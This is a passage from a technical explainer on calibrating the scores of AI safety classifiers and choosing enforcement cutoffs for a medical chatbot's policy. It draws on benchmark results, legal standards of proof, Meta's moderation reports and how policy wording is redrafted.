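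Scores from individual wordings were badly overconfident. With a typical wording, confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. On UnsafeBench, for example, Gemma 3 had 99% confidence and 75% accuracy. For all 14 combinations of model and test set, the typical wording had a higher log loss than scoring every case 0.5.

Averaging the 15 scores helped considerably without any labels. If three wordings give 0.99, 0.95 and 0.04, the average is 0.66, so disagreement between wordings lowers the confidence. The average had a lower log loss than the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations. Using all 15 wordings requires 15 runs per case, but using only three gave about 60% of the typical gain.

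The researchers could instead use the 8,109 labeled training images from UnsafeBench to choose one wording and recalibrate it. They also recalibrated the average and tested both on new cases from each test set. The figures below are averages over the seven models, and the baseline for comparison is a constant score equal to the share of unsafe training images.

| Score | Runs per case | UnsafeBench: log loss | UnsafeBench: ECE | HoliSafe-Bench: log loss | HoliSafe-Bench: ECE |
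|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15, not recalibrated | 15 | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.743 | 0.163 |
| One wording, recalibrated | 1 | 0.546 | 0.042 | 0.680 | 0.133 |
| Average of 15, recalibrated | 15 | 0.566 | 0.049 | 0.651 | 0.097 |
| Constant of 0.403 | 0 | 0.666 | 0.022 | 0.685 | 0.026 |

On UnsafeBench, the recalibrated single wording had a lower log loss than the recalibrated average for all seven models and needed a fifteenth of the computation. On HoliSafe-Bench, without refitting, the recalibrated average did better for six of the seven, but its advantage was statistically clear for only four and was by far the largest for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was one of two models whose single wording was recalibrated with isotonic regression, which is more flexible than the Platt scaling used for all the averages. Some of the reversal may therefore come from isotonic regression overfitting UnsafeBench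 rather than from averaging.

The constant has the lowest ECE in every column, although it gives every image the same score. Its log loss is higher than that of all the other scores on UnsafeBench, but on HoliSafe-Bench it is lower than that of the unrecalibrated average and only slightly higher than that of the single wording.

Log loss can also mislead when it is used to choose a wording before recalibration. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3, it led the researchers to pick a wording that usually scored safe images higher than unsafe ones. That wording had the lowest log loss because its errors were less confident than those of the other wordings. Choosing the wording and its recalibration together avoided this problem.

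Charles Weng and colleagues also tested whether a cutoff keeps its false-alarm rate on new material. They set each cutoff to flag at most 5% of the safe training images. On new UnsafeBench images, the false-alarm rate was 5.1% for the recalibrated single wording and 6.0% for the recalibrated average. On HoliSafe-Bench, the same cutoffs gave rates of 19.5% and 17.4%. At a rate of 17.4%, an operator of the medical chatbot who planned for 490 false alarms would get about 1,700.

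Recalibration could hardly have prevented this. Platt scaling moves the scores and the cutoff together, so it flags the same cases, and the average had the same false-alarm rates of 6.0% and 17.4% before recalibration. HoliSafe-Bench also tests a different task, judging an image combined with text, so a company that stays with one kind of content might see a smaller change.

### When the base rate changes

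A calibrated score stops being calibrated when violations become rarer, even if the interpreter is as good as before. Safety test sets often contain about as many violations as permitted cases, while only 2% of the medical replies are violations. The correction follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of a violation given the score = strength of the evidence × overall odds of a violation.

The strength of a score as evidence is how many times more often violating cases get that score than permitted ones do. Suppose the scores are calibrated on a test set where half of the cases are violations. The overall odds of a violation there are 1, and a score of 0.9 means odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the strength of the evidence is 9. In live traffic, where 2% of cases are violations, the overall odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying these odds by 9 gives 9/49, so the probability that a live case with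 this score is a violation is 9 / (9 + 49), about 15.5%.

In general, if the base rate changes from *b* to *b*′,

new odds = old odds × [*b*′ / (1 − *b*′)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

This is Platt scaling with *a* = 1 and a known *b*, here −ln 49 ≈ −3.9, so the only labels it needs are those used to estimate the new base rate. The ranking stays the same. In live traffic, a test-set score of 0.7 corresponds to a violation probability of about 4.5%, a score of 0.98 to 50%, and a score of about 0.995 to 80%.

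The share of unsafe posts can also rise after training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained when 20% of posts were unsafe and used after a wave of hostile content raised the share to 35%. By the formula, a post scored 0.5 would have a 68% chance of being unsafe after the rise.

The base rate can affect which scores look best. Charles Weng and colleagues compared the plain average of scores from 15 wordings with the score from a single wording, and reweighted their test sets to lower the share of unsafe cases. At the original rates of about 40% unsafe cases, the average had clearly lower ECE in 12 of the 14 combinations. At 5%, the average had clearly lower ECE in 10 combinations, and the single wording was clearly better in the other four.

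The formula assumes that the kinds of violating and permitted replies have not changed. A wave of hostile posts probably breaks this assumption, since new attackers tend to write posts that are harder for the classifier to recognize.

### Moving a correction to new material

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well recalibration carries over between tasks. Thirteen models stated the probability that an answer was correct, in eight areas including arithmetic, reading comprehension and programming. The researchers fitted each correction in one area and tested it in another. The table gives results for the eight main models, which had an average Brier score of 0.414 before correction.

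| Correction | Change in Brier score | Share of transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, fitted in the old area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt, fitted in the old area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic, fitted in the old area | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt plus a base-rate correction from unlabeled cases | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 labels from the new area | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt, fitted on 16 labels from the new area | −0.136 | 12% |

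Corrections fitted on sixteen labels from the new area gave better results than corrections fitted in the old one. But predicting 50% for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the best method in the table is only slightly better, at about 0.243. For these models, much of the gain probably came from pulling scores toward 0.5, which makes bad scores less harmful without making them informative. The small samples also caused problems for Platt scaling. In a fifth of the fits, *a* was below 0.01, which makes nearly all the scores equal.

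Stronger models had better raw scores, so a correction fitted in another area could worsen them more. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted in another area worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers, while using 16 labels from the new area improved it by 0.118 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern.

In simulated data where only the base rate changed, the base-rate correction lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and to 0.173 when the researchers supplied the true rates. Between real areas, the correction did more harm than good because other things changed too. A company should therefore use it when the share of violations changes but the kind of traffic stays the same, and collect new labels for a new product.

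Unlabeled traffic is not enough to determine whether scores are still calibrated. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a case in which every item looks identical. If the share of positive items could be either 25% or 75%, any score is off by at least 25 points in one of the two cases, and the unlabeled data are the same in both. A change in accuracy is not a reliable warning either. Its correlation with the effect of borrowed Platt scaling was 0.25 for one set of answers and 0.09 for another, neither clearly different from zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites research in which 50 labeled examples from the new data restored most of the lost calibration.

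### Calibration on borderline cases

Calibration on borderline cases depends on whose answers are used as the reference labels. If 65% of readers object to each of 100 replies and an interpreter scores every reply 0.65, the scores are calibrated against randomly chosen readers' answers, but their expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority view is 0.35. Recalibrating on majority labels would push these scores toward 1, and they would no longer show that 35% of readers don't object.

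Calibration also can't show why a score is in the middle. In one group of 100 replies scored 0.5, half might be clear violations and half clearly permitted, with the interpreter unable to tell which is which. In another, each reply might divide readers evenly. With one label per reply, both groups would contain about 50 violations, so both would look calibrated. Having a second reader label each reply would reveal the difference, because the two readers would always agree in the first group but only half the time in the second. A better interpreter could then sort the replies in the first group, but those in the second need a decision about the policy.

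Test sets often leave out disputed items. One of the sources for Safety-Flag has human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5. Hu counted 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as benign, and dropped everything rated 3. Extreme scores do best on the remaining items, and an interpreter gets no credit for correctly giving disputed items middling scores.

Even the items that remain can have doubtful labels. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 25 items from each of six sources. On five sources, both models agreed closely with the original labels (kappa of at least 0.84). On Aegis, their kappas with the original labels were only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. The models may share a bias, and 25 items is a small sample, but some of the apparent miscalibration on Aegis could be a disagreement about what the policy forbids.

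Wrong labels make a well-calibrated interpreter look overconfident. If an interpreter is right 99% of the time when it is 99% confident, but 5% of the labels are wrong at random, those decisions will match the labels only 94.1% of the time. Recalibrating on these labels would lower the scores to fit the labeling errors.

If several people rate each reply on a scale, the company can try to preserve the spread of their ratings. Subasic and colleagues do this by matching ranks, so the interpreter's 90th-percentile score becomes the 90th-percentile human rating. This avoids the tendency of ordinary fitting to pull predictions toward the average. But it matches only the overall distribution, so an interpreter could give the right number of middling scores to the wrong replies. The company therefore needs several readers' answers on the same replies to check whether readers really disagree about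 the ones with middling scores.

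## Choosing the cutoff

Even with calibrated scores, the company has to decide which replies to withhold, and that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Cutoffs from costs

Let *p* be the probability that a reply violates the policy, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Withholding the reply is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Sending it has an expected cost of *pM*. Withholding is therefore cheaper when

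*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/10. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the cutoff is 10/11, or about 0.91. This second ratio is one way to read the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Only the ratio matters, so the company doesn't have to put a dollar value on either mistake. It can ask its physicians how many harmless replies they would withhold to stop one harmful one.

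If the evidence of the interpreter in the running example follows the bell-curve model used earlier for readers, and its scores are calibrated, moving the cutoff has these effects on the 10,000 replies:

| Costs | Cutoff | Violations missed | Permitted replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is 9 times as costly | 0.10 | 38 | 201 | 45% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 89 | 26 | 81% |
| A false alarm is 10 times as costly | 0.91 | 149 | 2 | 97% |

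The interpreter's original decisions, with 20 misses and 490 false alarms, correspond to a cutoff of about 0.03. They suit a company that considers a miss about 29 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio of misses to false alarms can differ greatly from the weights used to set the cutoff. Blackstone's cutoff treats a false alarm as ten times as bad as a miss, but at that cutoff the system lets 149 violations through and withholds 2 permitted replies, a ratio of about 75 to one.

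The formula needs calibrated scores because it compares a probability with a ratio of costs. As the previous section calculated, a score of 0.9 calibrated on a balanced test set means a probability of only 15.5% when 2% of replies are violations. A company that sets its cutoff at 0.9 intends to treat a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, but in live traffic it would treat a miss as more than five times as bad as a false alarm.

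The harm from a mistake also varies between cases under the same policy. The advice to stop taking allergy tablets had a 5% chance of being a violation, but it could kill someone who takes steroids. If missing that violation would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the right cutoff is about 0.01 and the system should not send the reply. The blister reply was 95% likely to be a violation, but if missing it would be a fiftieth as bad as a false alarm, the right cutoff is 0.98 and the system should send it. No single cutoff gives the right decision for both replies, so the company could set separate cutoffs for topics such as first aid and stopping a medicine.

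### Standards of proof

Courts have long used different cutoffs for different stakes. In most US civil cases, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, which is the cutoff the formula gives when the two mistakes are equally bad. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The "clear and convincing evidence" standard lies between these two and applies to matters such as ending a parent's rights.

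*Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982) reports a survey of judges on what these standards mean. Later writers usually give the judges' average answers as roughly 55% for the ordinary civil standard, 75% for clear and convincing evidence and 90% for reasonable doubt. The last figure is close to Blackstone's 91%, though an average can hide a lot of disagreement between judges. McCauliff also warns that inventing further standards confuses the people who must apply them.

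Courts nevertheless rarely give juries a number. One reason is that by setting one, they would openly accept some wrongful convictions. With a 90% cutoff, for example, juries would convict defendants who are 91% likely to be guilty, and 9% of those defendants would be innocent. Another reason is that jurors can't tell exactly how probable they think guilt is, and nobody has checked whether a juror who feels 90% sure is right 90% of the time.

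Deciding by probability alone also leads to results that many lawyers reject. If 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 400 paid, any given spectator is 60% likely to have sneaked in, but few people would hold a random spectator liable on that basis. An interpreter can make the same kind of inference if it scores a post highly mainly because of who wrote it.

A second puzzle arises when a claim has several parts. A plaintiff may have to prove both negligence and injury. If each is 60% likely and they are independent, each passes the civil standard, but the probability that both are true is only 36%. The medical policy is similar, because a violating reply must be both medical advice and harmful. An interpreter that scores each part at 0.7 and compares each score with a cutoff of 0.5 would withhold a reply that is only 49% likely to be a violation. The company should instead apply the cutoff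 to the probability that both parts are true.

Some legal scholars conclude that legal standards of proof are not probabilities. They think a judge or jury compares its belief in a fact with its belief in the opposite, and sets aside any belief left uncommitted because the evidence is thin. According to *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, the philosopher Larry Laudan objected that the criminal standard turns support from the evidence into subjective confidence, and that it acquits many guilty defendants. Without a numerical standard, it is hard to check how many. A company that deliberately leaves its cutoff vague would have the same difficulty checking its own errors.

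The cost formula treats the cases as fixed, but people adjust their conduct to the cutoff. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) looks for the evidence threshold that most improves social welfare. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless acts that might look harmful. Suppose a health forum lowers its cutoff and removes 40 more harmful posts and 60 more harmless ones each month. If 100 sellers of miracle cures also stop posting, and 500 patients stop describing their own treatment, most of the effect won't appear in the forum's moderation data. The base rate of harmful posts also changes, so the old calibration no longer holds.

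### Labeled data, budgets and capacity

Many researchers choose the cutoff with the best F1 on labeled data so they don't have to estimate how bad a false flag is relative to a missed violation. This choice still implies a ratio between the two. F1 equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of violations. Flagging one more case that has probability *p* of being a violation adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if *p* is greater than F1/2. With calibrated scores, the cutoff that maximizes F1 is therefore half of the maximum F1.

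For the running example, the best F1 is about 68% and the cutoff that achieves it is about 0.34, as if a miss were twice as serious as a false alarm. A worse interpreter would have a lower best F1 and a lower cutoff, as if misses had become more serious. Nobody at the company chose either ratio. Maximizing F1 is reasonable for comparing models on a shared test set, but it is a poor way to decide what users see.

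A fixed false-alarm budget works better when the company knows how many harmless replies it is willing to withhold but can't put a number on the harm of a miss. With a budget of 1%, it scores 1,000 permitted replies and sets the cutoff at the score that only ten of them reach. This requires no calibration, and permitted replies are easy to collect. In the running example, the budget allows 98 false alarms, and misses rise from 10% to about 27%. The false-alarm rate may exceed the budget on new material, as it did with HoliSafe-Bench in the previous section.

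If misses are the mistake the company can't tolerate, it can fix the miss rate instead. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a study of checks on AI agents' actions, Ray (2026) recommends stating a concrete target for both errors, such as at most 5% misses and at most 10% false alarms.

Review capacity can also set the cutoff. If reviewers can read 300 replies a day, the system sends them the 300 with the highest scores. This needs only a good ranking, and it makes full use of the reviewers. However, the cutoff depends on the rest of the day's traffic. A reply that reaches a reviewer on a quiet Monday may go unread on Tuesday because 300 higher-scoring ones arrived. Capacity is a sensible basis for a review queue, but automatic removal on the same basis would treat identical replies differently.

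### Certifying an error rate

A cutoff that worked on past cases may have worked by luck. Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that no more than 1% of a certain kind of decision is wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of finding no errors in *n* random cases would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

so the company needs 299 cases without an error. If it finds one error, it needs 473 cases. The interpreter also has to be much better than 1% to have a good chance of passing. With a true error rate of 0.5%, it would get through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time.

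Learn-then-test applies this reasoning to a list of possible cutoffs. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) uses it to limit the share of violations among the cases that a system lets through. The method tests the cutoffs in an order fixed beforehand. For each cutoff, it counts the violations among the labeled cases let through, then calculates the probability of seeing that many or fewer if the true share were at the limit. If this probability is low enough, the cutoff is certified. Testing stops at the first cutoff that fails, and the system uses the certified cutoff that lets the most cases through. If none is certified, the system blocks everything.

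Messoudi and Mansar compared this with two simpler rules. The first sets the cutoff equal to the limit, which would be safe with calibrated scores because every case let through would have a probability below the limit. The second picks the most permissive cutoff that met the limit on the labeled cases. The researchers tested 47 combinations of scoring model and dataset, covering content moderation, attacks on AI systems and document filtering, with limits from 5% to 50%, for a total of 282 settings. No rule produced a measurable result in all of them.

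| Rule | Settings measured | Over the limit on new cases | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff equal to the limit | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points |
| Fitted on labeled cases | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points |
| Learn-then-test, 90% confidence | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points |

The first rule failed because the scores were badly calibrated. It let through too many unsafe prompts in some cases and blocked too many harmless ones in others. On one set of user prompts, 60.9% of those that a model called Span-01 let through were unsafe, though the limit was 15%. On another set, a model called Jev let through only 68.7% of the harmless prompts, while a cutoff chosen by learn-then-test let through 96.8% and stayed within the limit. The fitted rule chose cutoffs that only just met the limit, so, unsurprisingly, about half of them exceeded it on new cases.

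Learn-then-test had a low failure rate partly because it did not certify a cutoff in the hard settings. It certified none in 129 of the 282 settings, and at the 5% limit it certified a cutoff for only 10 of the 47 combinations.

In these datasets, between 44% and 67% of cases belonged to the class the system had to catch, so a limit of 5% was demanding. The same limit would be meaningless for the medical chatbot, because only 2% of replies would be violations even if the system sent every one. The interpreter in the running example passes 9,330 replies, of which 20, or about 0.2%, are violations. To certify a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the company would need 2,995 passed replies with no violations.

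Conformal methods need fewer cases but give a weaker guarantee. They assume exchangeability, which here means that a new violation is equally likely to fall at any rank among the known ones. If the company has *n* known violations and sets the cutoff at their lowest score, a new violation has at most a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of scoring below it. Limiting misses to 5% takes 19 known violations, and limiting them to 1% takes 99. These limits hold on average over the samples the company might have drawn, while learn-then-test gives a stated confidence in the cutoff the company actually chose.

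Ray tested a conformal cutoff on 23 models that judged 132 instructions for AI agents, 35 of them attacks. With a miss limit of 5%, the method blocked everything for every model. Only half of the attacks, 17 or 18, were used to set the cutoff, which was too few for even a perfect model to meet the limit. With a limit of 10%, one model missed only 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the permitted instructions. Because violations are scarce, the company would have to label about 5,000 random medical replies to find 99 of them.

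None of these guarantees covers traffic that differs from the labeled sample, or users who probe the system for what it misses. They also depend on the labels being correct, because a miss is counted only when the labelers' judgment makes it one. An overall guarantee can hold while the system does far worse in one language or on one topic. A certificate for the cases let through doesn't limit false alarms, so a system that blocks everything can satisfy it.

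### Strict, moderate and loose settings

A company may serve customers with different tolerances for risky content, such as schools, the general public and hospitals. Ding and colleagues built FlexGuard for such cases. Its severity score has five levels of 20 points each. The strict setting flags content that scores 20 or above, the moderate setting 40 or above, and the loose setting 60 or above. The cost formula does not apply to these cutoffs because the score is not a probability.

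The researchers also built a test with 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 chatbot replies, each labeled for severity from benign to extreme. Under the strict setting, everything above benign is a violation. Under the loose setting, only high and extreme are. They compared the fixed cutoffs with cutoffs chosen for the best F1 on a separate labeled sample. They also gave GPT-5 written instructions for each setting and asked for a yes or no. The table shows F1 scores.

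| Method | Prompts: strict | Prompts: moderate | Prompts: loose | Replies: strict | Replies: moderate | Replies: loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, cutoffs 20/40/60 | 80.6% | 83.6% | 76.6% | 75.8% | 83.2% | 77.0% |
| FlexGuard, fitted cutoffs | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.3% | 75.8% | 82.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5, strictness in the wording | 71.0% | 77.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 81.3% | 76.9% |

Fitting the cutoffs raised the average from 80.3% to 81.8% on prompts and from 78.7% to 80.3% on replies. Nearly all of the gain on replies came from the loose setting, and the fitted cutoffs did slightly worse than the fixed ones in the moderate setting. A company with a few hundred labels should probably fit its cutoffs, but one without labels can start with the fixed ones and lose little.

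GPT-5's lower averages, 73.3% and 77.4%, are weak evidence against putting strictness in the wording, because GPT-5 and FlexGuard are different models and FlexGuard's training used the same kind of severity rubric as the labelers did. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same model.

The test also shows that the best-F1 rule can fail badly. Half of the items are benign, so a program that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7% in the strict setting. Llama Guard 3 got that score on both prompts and replies with its fitted cutoffs, up from 48.3% and 59.4% with its ordinary decisions. The rule apparently raised its F1 by making it flag everything. On replies in the moderate setting, another safety model, WildGuard, fell from 77.5% to 54.5%, which is the score for flagging everything in that setting. That fit probably went wrong, which would exaggerate FlexGuard's lead over WildGuard.

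### Strictness in the wording or in the cutoff

The medical company could become more lenient by changing "harmful medical advice" to "medical advice that causes clear and significant harm", or by keeping the wording and raising the cutoff. If the policy team changes the wording and the engineers raise the cutoff, each group may think it has made the only adjustment.

Suppose a reply recommends a dose that would probably damage the user's liver. The interpreter gives it a probability of 0.97 under the original wording and 0.80 under the new one.

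| Wording | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" (0.97) | Withheld | Withheld |
| "Clear and significant harm" (0.80) | Withheld | Sent |

With either change alone, the reply is still blocked, but with both it gets through. Strictness can also be counted twice, when a policy requires the interpreter to choose "violation" if in doubt and the company also sets a cutoff of 0.1.

The word "significant" describes how serious the harm must be. That is part of what the policy forbids, so it belongs in the wording, preferably with examples. "Clear" describes how sure the interpreter must be, so it belongs in the cutoff. Criminal law likewise defines theft in a statute and sets in a separate standard how certain the jury must be. If the statute covered only "clear theft", prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the theft was clear.

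Keeping the cutoff separate from the policy's wording lets the same policy serve both a filter that withholds replies and a log that only records them, with a different cutoff for each. Moving a cutoff is also predictable, because raising it can only reduce the number of flags, and the existing labels and calibration remain valid. Editing the wording can change which replies are violations, so it requires new labels. It can also have a much larger effect than intended, as Weng, Feng and Xie's switch from a strict policy to a lenient one suggested.

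There is good reason to rely more on the policy's wording. Users can read a policy but usually can't see the cutoff, so a company could raise or lower it to become much stricter without telling anyone. Wording is also the only available control for interpreters that return only a yes or a no, and for the many reasoning models whose scores are so close to 0 or 1 that moving the cutoff changes almost nothing. Even when the cutoff does have an effect, raising it tends to exclude mild cases as well as doubtful ones, because interpreters tend to be less sure that a mild harm counts as "harmful".

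The company can solve the visibility problem by publishing the cutoff or the error rates it produces. For interpreters with calibrated scores, the company should therefore use the policy's wording to define how serious a violation must be and the cutoff to set how much certainty enforcement requires. If the interpreter gives only a verdict, the company has to state the required certainty in the policy and should not add more leniency in a later step. The main exception is a severity score like FlexGuard's, where the cutoff sets how serious a violation must be. In that case, the company should publish what each level means and leave words like "significant" out of the policy.

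### Two cutoffs with human review between them

A system that can ask a person has a third option. It can pass cases with low scores, flag those with high scores and send the rest to a reviewer. The statistician C. K. Chow gave the basic rule for declining to decide automatically in 1970. If a review costs *R* and the reviewer is always right, review is cheaper than passing a case when *pM* is greater than *R*, and cheaper than flagging it when (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than *R*. The two cutoffs are therefore

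lower = *R* / *M*, upper = 1 − *R* / *F*.

Suppose a review costs $1, a false alarm $5 and a miss $45. Without reviewers, the system would flag cases with a probability above 0.1. With reviewers, it passes cases below about 0.02, flags those above 0.8 and sends the rest to a person. The advice to stop taking allergy tablets, with a probability of 0.05, would have passed under the single cutoff but now goes to a reviewer. If a review costs more than $4.50, it isn't worthwhile for any case, because the two cutoffs meet at 0.1 when the cost reaches $4.50.

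Reviewers make mistakes, which lowers the upper cutoff a great deal. If they miss 5% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of permitted cases, the range for review shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.54. Above 0.54, enforcing without review does less harm on average, despite some false alarms, than risking that a reviewer passes a real violation. The calculation also assumes that each case has a right answer. The decision on a borderline case may depend on which reviewer gets it, so if the queue contains many such cases, that is a reason to change the policy.

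Review before a decision works better for posts and account bans than for live chat, where the user is waiting. For replies in the middle range, a chatbot could leave out the dose, suggest asking a pharmacist, and log the exchange for later review. Messoudi and Mansar study systems with no reviewer, which must block or keep every uncertain case by default.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes both ends of such a range. The company raised the thresholds for automatic removal and in some cases required several layers of review first. It also began using language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models classified them as permitted with high confidence.

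### Meta's change of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's automated filters would look only for illegal content and severe violations. Meta would wait for someone to report a post before acting on lesser violations. The filters would also need "much higher confidence" before removing anything, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. Zuckerberg said the trade-off was that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

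Meta has since published several figures on wrongful removals. The last column below gives the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, meaning its share of all content views.

| Period | Wrongful removals | Violent and graphic content |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals may be mistakes | 0.06–0.07% |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
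| End of 2025 | Rate steady, apart from a brief rise due to a bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Mid-2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

By the middle of 2025, US mistakes had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). But the number of mistakes also falls when a platform removes less. A platform that goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 500 with 75 has halved its mistakes, but its precision is still 85%. Meta did act on less content in several policy areas, so precision is the better measure. If the estimate for December 2024 is comparable with the later ones, global precision rose from between 80% and 90% to a little over 90%, a smaller improvement than the fall in US mistakes suggests.

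Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. For every 100 billion posts and comments, that could still be nearly 100 million mistakes.

Precision doesn't measure missed violations because, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains, reviewers label only a sample of the content that the company acted on. Meta's main evidence on violations that stayed up is prevalence, which has roughly tripled since 2024 for violent and graphic content on Facebook. It is unclear how much of this rise comes from higher cutoffs. Meta attributed part of the first increase to its work on reducing mistakes, and the increase in the third quarter of 2025 largely to changes in reviewer training, which affected how reviewers labeled the samples. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest increase to real-world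 events. It also reports less nudity on Facebook, which Meta credits to language models.

Meta also loosened its written rules on subjects such as immigration and gender in January 2025, so it changed the wording and the cutoff at about the same time. Prevalence counts only what the current rules forbid, so looser rules can lower it even if people see the same posts. Outside measurements help with this problem. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. That count can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the cutoffs either.

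Wrongful restrictions continued in the fall of 2026, affecting the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a Senate candidate in Florida. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. Meta employees have also complained that its newer AI systems handle nuance badly, especially outside English. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that the company replied that, in its latest tests, these systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people while finding 10% more violations. If so, the systems separate violations from permitted posts better than people do, since moving a cutoff alone would improve one figure and worsen the other. But these averages don't show how well the systems handle nuance in other languages.

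### Policies that no guard can enforce perfectly

For some policies, no cutoff or interpreter could eliminate both kinds of error. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* for guards, which are programs that read a model's output and either block it or pass it. They assume that the model could produce any finite text. A guard that blocked every forbidden text and passed every permitted one would then be an algorithm that decides, for every text, whether the policy forbids it, and for some policies no such algorithm exists.

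A list of banned phrases passes this test because a program can search any text for them, but a ban on code that would ever delete the user's files fails it. For any program, one can write a second that runs the first and deletes the files if the first finishes. A perfect guard would have to block the second program if and only if the first would finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. Any guard that blocks all the forbidden code must therefore block infinitely many harmless programs too.

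This result has limited practical force. Real chatbots have a maximum output length, so the set of possible outputs is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate, because the infinitely many texts a guard gets wrong could be ones that hardly anyone ever sees. Sometimes the company can also avoid the problem by checking actions instead of text. A monitor that intercepts every command a program issues can block exactly those that delete files, without predicting what the program will do.

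The medical policy has a more basic problem because "harmful" has no exact definition that an algorithm could apply. Amer and colleagues' main recommendation still fits it well. Instead of saying that a system must never produce something defined by its meaning or effect, a rule should state a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and kind of attacker. Attackers need a separate error rate because a low average can hide frequent failures against them. If one user in 1,000 is trying to extract dangerous advice and succeeds half the time, 10,000 uses will produce about five such replies, even if the system never fails with anyone else.

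The company could state, for example, that its system may miss at most 10% of violations and withhold at most 5% of permitted replies. It would check both rates every month on a random sample of live replies labeled by physicians, and separately test the system against deliberate attacks. It would also name the person who can change the cutoff when either rate exceeds its limit.

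## Rewriting a policy so that it can be enforced consistently

A cutoff sets how certain the company must be before it withholds a reply, but it doesn't define "harmful". When careful readers disagree because they interpret the policy differently, someone has to change its wording.

In each round of redrafting, the company collects hard cases, has several interpreters judge them, and finds and rewrites the words that caused each disagreement. It then tests the new text on cases it did not use for the rewriting, and recalibrates the scores, because the new text changes them.

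### One round with the medical policy

Randomly sampled conversations are a poor source of hard cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from principles Anthropic had published for its Claude models. One rule forbids specific medical advice but allows general medical discussion. A model judged 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations under twelve readings of each rule, and this rule was among the five on which the readings differed least. Most of those conversations presumably had nothing to do with medicine, so the result is weak evidence that the rule is clear. Better sources are replies that score close to the cutoff, replies that get different decisions on different runs, and successful appeals.

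Suppose the company collects 120 hard replies from these sources. It uses 40 for the rewriting and sets 80 aside for the test. Five interpreters judge each reply: three language models from different developers, a physician and a member of the policy team. Here are four replies that split them under the old clause, "The assistant must not give harmful medical advice":

| Reply | Votes for "violation" | Point in dispute | Under the new clause |
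|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy adult can take 2,400 mg of ibuprofen a day | 3 of 5 | Is exceeding the package limit harmful in itself? | Violation |
| Stop your allergy tablets now that the season is over | 2 of 5 | Does an unlikely but serious harm count? | Violation |
| Pop a small blister with a needle | 3 of 5 | Does a minor harm count? | Permitted |
| In one trial, patients took 3,000 mg a day | 2 of 5 | Is reporting a study advice? | Permitted |

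The policy's author decides each point and writes a new clause: "The assistant must not advise taking more of a medicine than the package allows for the patient's age, or advise stopping a medicine without first asking which one it is. Saying that an amount is safe counts as advice, but reporting a study's results does not."

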